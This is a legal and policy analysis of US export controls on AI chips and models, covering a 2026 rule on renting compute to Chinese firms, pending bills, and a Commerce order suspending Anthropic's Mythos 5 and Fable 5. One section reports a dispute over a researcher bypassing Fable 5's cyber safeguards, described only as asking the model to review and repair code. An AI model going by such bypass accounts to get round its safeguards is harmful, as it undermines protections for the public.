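Morrison Foerster lists the covered items: the chips in 3A090, the computers in 4A090, the related ".z" products, and the software and technology that go with them. High-bandwidth memory sold separately is not covered. BIS will review applications case by case.

The EAR defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness from a person deliberately avoiding the facts. A chip seller therefore can't protect itself by declining to ask who will rent the machines. BIS expects exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including who owns them directly and indirectly.

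The rule classifies customers by where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Singapore subsidiary of a Hangzhou company therefore counts as Chinese, but a French bank doesn't become Chinese by employing a Chinese citizen. This test is much easier to apply than the one in the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which depended on the nationality of each user. Customers can't avoid the rule by renting through an intermediary, because the rule covers "direct or indirect access".

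Chinese companies may rent any amount of computing power for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media company shows. This use is exempt because BIS considers it less of a threat. But recommender systems can run on the same chips as language models, and a data center may not know which of the two its customer is running. The company that asked for the 2009 opinion wrote that cloud providers could not see which applications their customers ran.

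The rule also applies if a data center changes customers. Suppose a company in Johor imports 2,000 H100s for Malaysian banks, then leases them to a Chinese developer a year later. The company needs a license at that point, even though the import was lawful. A new owner of the chips would need one too, even if it had no part in the original purchase.

A data center that was already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. If it continues without one, it will "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a business that has to buy new chips every few years. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements are open to dispute.

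The rule's other main part requires a license for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. American buyers are exempt, but the exemption requires monthly reports, as Stan notes, and doesn't cover section 744.24. An American cloud company that buys chips for its Singapore data center therefore doesn't need the country license, but it must still apply for a license under section 744.24 if it knows that the data center will serve Chinese companies above the threshold.

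The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five. BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip licensing on governments that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister told data centers to comply. Singapore's government said it did not condone companies that used their association with the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

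### How many chips the threshold allows

Nvidia's datasheets give the figures needed to convert the threshold into a number of chips. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832. The datasheet for the GB200, a Blackwell product that Nvidia sells in racks of 72 chips, implies 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second per chip, or a TPP of 40,000. Nvidia's announced figures for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, imply a TPP of about 140,000.

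| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 (2022) | 15,832 | 758 |
| GB200 (2024) | 40,000 | 301 |
| Rubin (2026) | about 140,000 | about 86 |

Four GB200 racks are just below the threshold, and five exceed it. Indosat's 2,300 Blackwell chips would be more than seven times the threshold. The 300 servers in Malaysia would be about three times the threshold if they were H100 servers with the usual eight chips each.

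A data center can still do useful work below the licensing threshold. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. The same training would take about five months on 757 H100s, the most that a data center could rent out without a license. Reaching 10^26 operations, the threshold in the old entry for model weights, would take more than ten years on those chips.

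A customer could also rent from several data centers. The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Three unconnected operators could each rent 700 H100s to a Chinese company, and the three amounts would not be combined. This helps less with training, which needs fast connections between chips, because sites with such connections are more likely to count as linked. It works well for running a finished model, since each site can hold its own copy and serve different users.

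It is less clear whether several customers are counted together or separately. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to power provided to "companies". A data center that rents 100 H100s to each of eight Chinese start-ups needs a license only if the customers are counted together. The firm says companies should raise the threshold and the method of adding up computing power in their comments.

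### A condition attached to the chip

BIS regulates the rental of computing power by putting a condition on the chip, which remains subject to the EAR after it leaves the United States. BIS already restricts many items according to their end use, and Section 744.24 makes serving large Chinese customers a restricted end use too. BIS did not redefine renting out computing power as an export, a change that would have contradicted its own opinions.

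The EAR define an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within a foreign country, so a chip can be transferred without moving. When the company in Johor leases its H100s to a Chinese developer, the chips stay in their racks but their use changes, and BIS can treat that change as a transfer that needs a license.

The method has a precedent in a 2009 Bureau of Industry and Security opinion about computers exported under a license exception that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, in person or over a network. The bureau said the ban would still apply if the computer's owner used it to provide a service that the EAR didn't cover. But it exempted clouds that spread work across many machines, because nobody could tell which machine a given user had reached. The 2026 rule avoids this problem by measuring the total computing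 power that a data center provides to Chinese companies, so nobody has to trace a customer to a particular chip.

In May 2025 BIS warned in a policy statement that exporters might need a license if they knew a foreign cloud company would use their chips to train AI models for Chinese customers to use for weapons or military intelligence. In January 2026 it required buyers of the H200 in China to screen out unauthorized remote users. The November rule goes further than the 2025 statement because it applies to Chinese companies regardless of their purpose, except for the exempt recommender systems.

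The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", because Chinese companies already needed a license to own these chips anywhere in the world. It argues that rented computing power can train and run models that support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation just as well as computing power a company owns. Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows the older position on remote use but does not entirely overturn it.

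### Model answers and servers in America

It is less clear what happens if a data center in Malaysia runs a language model itself and sells only the answers to Chinese companies. BIS's introduction supports a broad reading, since it mentions "training or running" advanced models and covers computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company, directly or indirectly. A data center that used 5 percent of its 16,000 H100s to answer Chinese customers' requests would devote 800 chips to them, which is above the threshold.

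On a narrower reading, a customer has access to computing power only if it can decide what the chips do. A customer that buys a model's answers doesn't control the machine or choose the program, and its requests may take only a fraction of a second on hardware shared with thousands of others. The broad reading is easier to defend if a Chinese company has reserved a fixed number of chips for its requests. To apply it to ordinary shared access, BIS would have to decide how much of a data center's TPP to attribute to each customer.

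The rule's main mechanism does not cover chips in the United States. If Nvidia sells H100s to a data center in Virginia, nobody has exported them, and the sale is not an in-country transfer either, because that can only happen in a foreign country. A company in Hangzhou could therefore still rent thousands of H100s in Virginia under this rule, though a Malaysian data center would need a license to rent it 758 of them. The distinction makes some sense because American investigators and courts can reach an operator in Virginia much more easily than one in Malaysia, although the customer gets the same computing power from either.

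The same gap exists for a model hosted in the United States, because the chips are in the country and the weights remain on the provider's servers. If the customer receives a non-public app, the 2009 opinion would treat it as an export, but the provider could let customers use a web browser instead. The only other possible export is the model's answers. BIS cannot use the chip rule's method here, because no exported item stays in a foreign country under a condition that the provider could later break.

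The method would work better if the developer copied its weights to a data center abroad, for example to give European customers faster answers. The copy would be an exported item, so BIS could set conditions on whom the model serves. BIS would first have to write such a control, since the November rule deleted the only list entry for model weights. The developer could also avoid the control by serving all its customers from the United States, whereas a data center operator in Johor could not move its chips to Virginia so easily.

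### Two bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would close these gaps by amending ECRA. The President can already control and license exports and in-country transfers, and the Act would add remote access. The House bill, as quoted by Latham & Watkins, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item subject to US jurisdiction, over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The access can be deliberate, reckless or negligent.

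Items subject to the EAR include nearly everything in the United States, so the bill would let BIS restrict the rental of chips in Virginia. The same wording could cover a hosted model if using the model counts as access to its weights. Restrictions would take effect only after BIS wrote rules on which items, users and uses need a license. The Senate version mentions training models that could help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

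The House passed an earlier version of the bill in September 2024, which stalled in the Senate, and passed the current one by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. According to Latham & Watkins, the bill was still waiting in the Senate Banking Committee in March and had a fair chance of eventually becoming law. In November, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reported that lawmakers were trying to include several export control measures in the annual defense bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so it is a common route for measures that have stalled in committee.

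Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate version, argued that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for the remote use of advanced chips. A company challenging the November rule in court could quote him. BIS could reply that the rule requires licenses for transfers of chips, which it has always had authority over, and that Congress would still need to act before BIS could license remote access.

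Companies that rent out computing power have practical objections to controls on access. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns that customers could lose service while a license application is pending, and that the bill's wording covers far more than AI chips. In January 2025, Ken Glueck, executive vice president of the cloud company Oracle, argued that the AI Diffusion Rule's limits on American cloud services abroad would hand the market to Chinese competitors. For offshore chips, that depends on whether Chinese suppliers can provide enough computing power to replace what the rule takes away.

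The Cloud Security Act is a narrower bill. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it on June 26, 2026, and it had not become law when the November rule took effect. Existing law restricts what cloud companies may tell the government about their customers. According to the news agency IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), the bill would let them voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. Moolenaar said the bill would require companies to verify their users' identities, but this does not match the voluntary reporting that IANS describes, under which a company could still rent out chips without asking who its customers were.

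## Whether using a model counts as an export

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get an export license before letting foreigners use two of its AI models. The order depended on a new reading of the law, because BIS had told cloud companies since 2009 that using software on someone else's server is generally not an export. The department lifted the order after 18 days, before any court had ruled on it, so it is still unsettled whether foreigners' use of a model hosted by an American company counts as an export.

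### From June 12 to July 1

Anthropic gave a limited group of companies and institutions access to its first Mythos model in April. Fortune (2026) reports that the company thought the model was too good at finding software security flaws to distribute more widely. On June 9, Anthropic released Mythos 5, for government bodies and selected companies, and Fable 5, a version for the general public. Fable 5 had safeguards that passed certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to a different model.

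Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then told the administration that one of its researchers had found a way around those safeguards. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), officials asked Anthropic to pause the release, but the company did not.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company needed a license before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under ECRA, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

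The order covered foreign citizens living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

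After two weeks of talks, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement on June 26 for a list of named organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 organizations, all American. Everyone else still needed a license, and nothing changed for Fable 5. Lutnick also reserved the right to revise the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

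Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30. Anthropic restored access from July 1.

### Two accounts of the safeguard failure

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein summarizes. Sacks said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. An administration official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks.

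Anthropic disputed nearly all of this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to review and repair some code. According to the statement, the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic also said that its own teams and outside testers, including the US government, had together spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a way to broadly unlock the model's cyber abilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

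Neither side published the test, so outsiders can't judge how serious the failure was. As the dispute ended, Lutnick wrote on June 26 that appropriate safeguards were in place, but Axios could not establish what Anthropic had changed. Semafor reports that officials also thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecom company. That is a much more ordinary reason for an export control than a flaw in a product's safeguards, but Lutnick gave neither reason in his first letter.

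### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, confirming most lawyers' guess that it was an is-informed letter. Earlier is-informed letters usually concerned chip sales to particular buyers in China, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this one's breadth unprecedented. Lutnick cited one section of ECRA and one of the EAR.

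The ECRA provision is section 4817(b)(1) in the U.S. Code, on emerging technology. It requires the Commerce Secretary to control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". This plainly authorizes letters. But subsection (a) describes how the government identifies the technology. Several departments have to take part, they have to consider whether foreign countries are developing the same thing, and the process must "include a notice and comment period".

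Nobody outside the government knows of any such process for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, which were three days old. In a June 18 letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the process and, if not, what allowed it to skip it. The department could cite BIS's November 2018 request for public comment on AI as a possible emerging technology. But that request covered fields as broad as computer vision and natural language processing, and a court might doubt that it identified two models released eight years later.

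Section 4817 contains two further limits. When the Secretary sets the level of control, he must consider which countries already face US restrictions, who will use the technology, and for what purpose. A license requirement that treats Canada like North Korea is hard to reconcile with that duty. The Secretary also may not use the section to control anything described in section 1702(b), a list of exemptions in sanctions law that includes "informational materials" such as books, films and news. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats this exemption as a limit on sanctions that the EAR lack. That is true of the EAR in general, but Congress wrote the exemption into section 4817, so it also limits controls under that section.

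Lutnick's other ground was section 744.22 of the EAR, which deals with goods and technology that could help foreign military intelligence. It allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to require a license for "specific exports" of any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that a military intelligence service will end up with it. The section covers the services of China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a few embargoed countries such as Iran. BIS presumes that it should deny applications for these licenses.

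The government can reasonably argue that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, would want a model that finds software flaws and could open an account through a front company in any country. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the public record supports some risk of this, but finds no precedent for using such a risk to require a license for every foreign person in the world. If a remote chance of diversion were enough to require a license, the words "specific exports" and the list of countries would have little effect.

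Section 744.22 has one advantage for the government, in that it requires no public comment. A narrower letter, limited to the listed countries and to customers who might be acting for them, would have had a much stronger legal basis. But both provisions apply only to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, so the government would still have had to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

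### Four things Anthropic might have exported

Lutnick imposed the requirement on the "Mythos or Fable models" without saying which part of a model he meant. He could have meant any of four parts, and the requirement would cover very different groups of people depending on which one.

| Possible export | Legal basis | Whose access would need a license |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Sending an item abroad, or releasing technology to a foreign person | Foreign employees who handle the weights |
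| The running model | The same, if using a model counts as receiving it | Every foreign user |
| Each answer | "Technology" includes information necessary to develop, produce or use an item | Foreign users who receive controlled information |
| The chance to distill the model | Release of technology | Foreign users who could train a rival model on the answers |

### The weights

Under the EAR, an export includes "sending or taking" an item out of the country, and a deemed export is a "release in the United States of 'technology' or source code" to a foreign person. If Anthropic emailed the weights of Mythos 5 to a firm in Seoul, it would almost certainly be exporting technology. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to the weights is probably a release.

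But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so this reading can't justify cutting off their access. It would apply only to employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein points out that these employees may include the researchers the company needs to repair its safeguards, which would make the control self-defeating.

The reading has a weakness even for employees, because people can't read weights any more than they can read object code, which the EAR exclude from deemed exports. Entry 4E091 had avoided this problem by classifying weights as technology, but BIS was no longer enforcing it. A foreign engineer who helps train a model also learns much about its design, and the law has always covered that kind of knowledge.

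### The running model

The government's order makes most sense if the running model is the item and letting someone use it is the export. The second letter supports this interpretation. In it, Lutnick exempted American institutions "and their foreign national employees", none of whom was going to receive the weights. They needed an exemption only if using the model alone required a license.

The government's best argument is that a customer can benefit from a model without having its weights. Someone with access to Mythos 5 can have it search code for flaws all day, and owning a copy would add little. ECRA also lists what an export "includes", which leaves some room for transactions that Congress did not name. Reddie describes the underlying logic as an analogy between giving someone an AI capability and giving them controlled technical knowledge.

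The analogy fails because a "release" has to reveal technology or source code. In the 2016 rule that set out the current definition, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not one either, as Harvard Law Review recounts. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 and reads the reply has learned nothing about its weights, architecture or code.

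The three BIS opinions on cloud computing support the same conclusion, as does the House's January vote to give BIS authority over remote access. Mayer Brown reads that bill as evidence that legislators thought BIS lacked the authority. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power an agency already has.

Mayer Brown also found no earlier case in which the department had treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology lists "models" with blueprints and diagrams, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, so it can't have referred to AI models of this kind.

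Anthropic might have had another defense for Fable 5, because Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes published technology and software, including material that anyone can get through an unrestricted subscription. Harvard Law Review calls this defense plausible, since hundreds of millions of people could use the model. But Anthropic gave the public only access to Fable 5 and kept the weights secret, so the defense works only if a court first accepts the government's claim that use of the model is itself the controlled item. Even then, Mythos 5 would not qualify, because it was available only to selected users.

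### Each answer

Rozenshtein suggests treating the model's answer as the export instead. The EAR cover information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If a model in Virginia writes instructions for repairing a missile guidance system and sends them to a customer in Minsk, the customer has received controlled technology. An American engineer would need a license to email the same instructions, and there is no obvious reason to exempt a company because its software wrote them.

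This reading avoids the argument about release, because the answer undoubtedly reaches the customer. It also explains why a failure of the safeguards might matter under export law. The safeguards keep controlled answers inside the company, so if someone gets around them, the company may be exporting technology without knowing it.

It does not support the order Lutnick issued. Almost all answers are recipes, contracts, homework and ordinary code, and no license requirement applies to them. As Harvard Law Review notes, Lutnick did not mention individual answers or name any controlled item they might help someone develop. Answers the model has not yet written provide at most potential access. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend the blanket ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters were unreliable. The whole case would then depend on the facts the two sides disputed.

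The answers at issue in June were also hard to classify. Since 2022 the control list has covered technology for developing "intrusion software", which is designed to defeat a computer's defenses, but the entry exempts information that people exchange to report a flaw and get it fixed. An answer that identifies a bug and supplies the fix could be controlled or exempt, depending on who asked for it and why. Much of a model's other security information comes from published papers and manuals, which are outside the EAR.

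A provider would also have only seconds to decide whether an answer is controlled before sending it, while an exporter can spend weeks classifying a technical drawing. Automatic filters already sort requests by subject, as Fable 5's did, and could perhaps be tuned to the control list for well-defined subjects such as missile parts. They would still make mistakes, and under the EAR a company can owe civil penalties even for an unintentional unlicensed export.

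### Distillation

The government could still argue that access to a model amounts to release, because anyone with access can extract the technology by distillation, training another model on millions of its answers. It could quote Anthropic, which has often warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have done this to its models.

Harvard Law Review argues that the possibility of distillation should not count as a release, by analogy with object code. The EAR exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled programmer can slowly work backward from it to an imperfect version of the source code.

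The comparison is strongest for foreigners in the United States, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports, and a company that sends object code abroad is still exporting software. The objection for users abroad is simpler, because Anthropic sends them neither source code nor object code, and the model they produce by distillation is a new one with different weights.

A completed distillation campaign would give the government a better case than access alone. If a company in Hangzhou had collected ten million answers and trained a model on them, BIS could argue that the answers, taken together, were information for developing that model. The agency could then send a letter about that company, or about customers who behave like it. Ordinary users ask far too few questions to distill a model, so the risk of distillation could support limits on volume but hardly a ban on all foreigners.

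### Sanctions and other routes

Sanctions law is attractive because it covers services, so the government would not have to prove an export. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the President can declare a national emergency and restrict dealings with foreign countries and their nationals. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers these sanctions, and its Russia program already restricts certain cloud-based services.

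Harvard Law Review nonetheless considers sanctions an even weaker basis for the June order than the EAR. IEEPA exempts informational materials, which arguably include a model's answers because they are text. OFAC has no close equivalent of the is-informed letter. The most relevant emergency seems to be the one President Trump declared in 2019 over threats to American communications technology, but it concerns products coming into the country from foreign adversaries. The Commerce Department also can't use OFAC's authority over cloud services to broaden the meaning of "release", because the two agencies act under different statutes.

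These objections are strongest against a worldwide ban. For a narrower purpose, such as stopping Anthropic from serving a particular Chinese military contractor, sanctions would probably work better than export controls. OFAC can add the contractor to its list of blocked parties, and American companies must then stop nearly all sales to it, whether or not a chatbot's reply counts as technology.

BIS has a similar power. It summarizes section 744.6 of the EAR as restricting what Americans may do to support certain weapons programs and military intelligence services. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) added the part on intelligence services and regulates Americans' activities as well as exports. In October 2022 BIS used section 744.6 to stop Americans from helping to run advanced chip factories in China, even if they supplied no controlled equipment.

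Running a model for the GRU would be support whether or not it was an export. BIS could therefore have told Anthropic that it needed a license to serve the listed intelligence services or anyone acting for them. Lutnick did not cite this section. It would have given him a sounder basis than section 744.22 for controlling a service, but it could not have justified cutting off a law office in Toronto.

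### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Only one customer is known to have challenged the order in court. Legion LegalTech, of San Jose, California, sells lawyers drafting and case-management software that it had built on Anthropic's models. Its development team includes Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23 it sued the government in federal court in Washington. The Next Web reports that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" in its complaint, because a software company can't recover the ground it loses to competitors during a suspension.

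Legion asked the court to cancel the order and to block it in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under ECRA and IEEPA and had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. Anthropic was not a party to the case.

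The claim under the Administrative Procedure Act faced a serious obstacle because ECRA exempts export control decisions from most of that act, including its provisions on judicial review. Legion would probably have had to show that Lutnick had acted outside ECRA altogether, and courts accept that argument only when an official has clearly overstepped. The missing comment period might have met that standard, because Congress required it in the same section that Lutnick cited. The meaning of "export" was less clear-cut. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to agencies, but judges still tend to give the government latitude on national security.

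No judge ruled on these questions because Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored international access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, an announcement by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

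The government could use the same method again with little legal risk. The department lifted the order a week after Legion sued, which removed the reason for the case. Anthropic, which had the most to lose, complied within hours and negotiated. A company in its position will usually do the same, because otherwise it would have to break the order or wait months for a ruling with its newest product off the market. So an order with a doubtful legal basis can be fully effective for as long as the government wants to keep it.

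### What Congress would have to add

Under present law, the only theory a court is likely to accept for a hosted model is that particular answers are controlled technology. Under that theory, BIS could require a license for an answer that explained how to build or repair a controlled item, and could punish a provider that knowingly sent one abroad. The weights theory would hold for actual copies of the weights. The other two theories would require a court to treat use, or the possibility of extraction, as a release, which contradicts BIS's own explanations of the term.

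BIS could fix part of this without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that it publish technical criteria for identifying worrying models under 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list for items that have no entry yet. BIS used this category in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyze satellite images. With published criteria, developers would know in advance which models the government worried about, but a list entry only identifies an item and doesn't make using it an export.

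Congress would first have to let BIS control remote use in its own right, as the Remote Access Security Act would do. The bill applies to the use of an "item", so it should state that someone who sends questions to a hosted model is using the model's weights. Otherwise the argument over whether this counts as an export could become an argument over whether it counts as using an item. Congress would also need to say how the exemption for informational materials applies to a model's answers, and the First Amendment would limit how far Congress could narrow that exemption.

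A control on using models would also have to specify whom it covers. A provider could apply the headquarters test from the November chip rule to its business customers more easily than a nationality test, but the headquarters test would not work for individuals.

Choosing the standard for restricting a model at all is harder. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent and grounded in technical facts. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a defined procedure. The four House members had asked Lutnick for much of what such a law would contain: the evidence he relied on, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted.

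Export law may be the wrong way to address some of the risks of model use. If a model's safeguards fail, an American criminal can exploit the failure as easily as a Russian one, and a license requirement for foreigners does not stop the American. Americans lost access to Fable 5 under the June order only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from other users. With reliable nationality checks, the company could have complied fully while still offering Americans the model with the same flaw.

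## How licenses are granted for chips and for models

BIS decides chip license applications under a written procedure, with time limits and a way to settle disagreements between departments. There is no published procedure for AI models. Since June 2026 the White House has asked developers to show the government their most capable models before release, under a framework it calls voluntary and keeps secret. In both cases the President and his appointees can largely decide the outcome.

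### A chip license from application to decision

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 H200 chips to a Chinese internet company. It files an application with BIS that lists the chips, their value, the buyer, the other parties to the sale and the intended use. Under a 1995 executive order, BIS has nine days to send the application to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval, denial or conditions. If a department misses the deadline, BIS can assume it doesn't object.

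If the departments disagree, a committee chaired by a Commerce Department official decides. A department that objects to the decision can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a cabinet-level board, and finally to the President. BIS has to decide the application or refer it to the President within 90 days. That limit doesn't count time BIS spends waiting for information from the applicant or assurances from a foreign government, so an application can take much longer.

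In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of license applications were stuck at BIS, and one official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. In fiscal year 2023, BIS handled 37,943 applications for all kinds of items. It took an average of 38 days per application and denied about 2 percent. The denial rate is low partly because companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal, and partly because BIS returns some applications without a decision.

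The review policy often matters more than the time limits. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial, so applicants had to persuade the departments to make an exception. In a case-by-case review, the departments weigh each sale without that presumption.

A license usually lasts four years and covers a stated quantity for named parties. BIS can attach conditions, such as a ban on resale or a duty to report deliveries. If BIS intends to refuse a license, it gives the company its reasons, as far as secrecy allows, and 20 days to respond. If BIS still refuses, the company can appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS. The company has little chance in court, as with other decisions under ECRA.

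BIS can also approve a buyer in advance. In 2024 it opened its "validated end user" program to data centers outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries. An operator describes its customers and its security, and may have to accept inspections. If the four departments agree, exporters can ship chips to the operator without a separate license for each sale. BIS can later withdraw the approval. In August 2025 it gave Samsung and SK Hynix 120 days' notice that it was ending similar approvals for their chip factories in China.

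### The H20 and the H200

The government has not applied these rules consistently to Nvidia's H20 chip. When it required a license for the H20 in April 2025, it told Nvidia that Chinese buyers might use the chip in a supercomputer. Three months later, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments of the unchanged chip, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the decision to trade talks with China over rare-earth magnets and said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

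In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales to China. President Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. The arrangement was legally doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and ECRA forbids charging a fee for a license application. The administration presented the payment as an agreement with the companies and published no rule explaining the terms.

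In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The chip has a TPP of 15,832, nearly seven times the H20's. This time the government would take 25 percent. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect the money as a tariff. Because the chips are made in Taiwan, it could tax them as imports and avoid the ban on export taxes.

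BIS wrote conditions for these sales in its January 2026 rule. Besides the independent testing and customer screening described earlier, it set three limits:

- The chip's TPP must be below 21,000 and its memory speed below 6.5 terabytes per second, which admits the H200 but excludes the newer Blackwell chips.
- Sales to China must not delay orders from American customers.
- The total computing power of a product's shipments to China must not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers.

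Members of both parties objected. At a House hearing that month, Republican Brian Mast, chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that China could overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely, Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports. A week later his committee voted 42 to 2 for his AI Overwatch Act, according to Roll Call (2026). The bill would let Congress block chip exports. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, endorsed a post on X that said the bill would handicap the President, ArcaMax reports. A Senate version left out the power to block sales but would ban exports of Blackwell chips.

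Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Mast published the license records on November 19, 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for the internet company Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. BIS granted the approvals within six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

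Tencent and Alibaba are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some approved buyers were added only after BIS had approved their licenses. The list doesn't prohibit exports, but the Defense Department also reviews license applications, so the government approved chip exports to companies that one of its reviewing agencies associates with the Chinese military.

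Kessler told Congress on July 14 that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China had its own restrictions, so an exporter needed permission from both governments. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August and reports that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

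Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved for Nvidia and AMD together. On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and left them out of its sales forecast, though licensing policy still allowed H200 sales at the end of 2026. Jensen Huang, who had argued for the sales, was briefly out of his job as chief executive at the time of the announcement.

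The government could reasonably relax its policy as newer chips appeared, and the January rule at least gave exporters public criteria. But the April 2025 concern about supercomputers applies more strongly to the H200 than to the H20. The payments don't reduce that risk, because a chip is equally useful to the Chinese military whether or not the Treasury receives a quarter of the price.

### A model release under the June 2026 order

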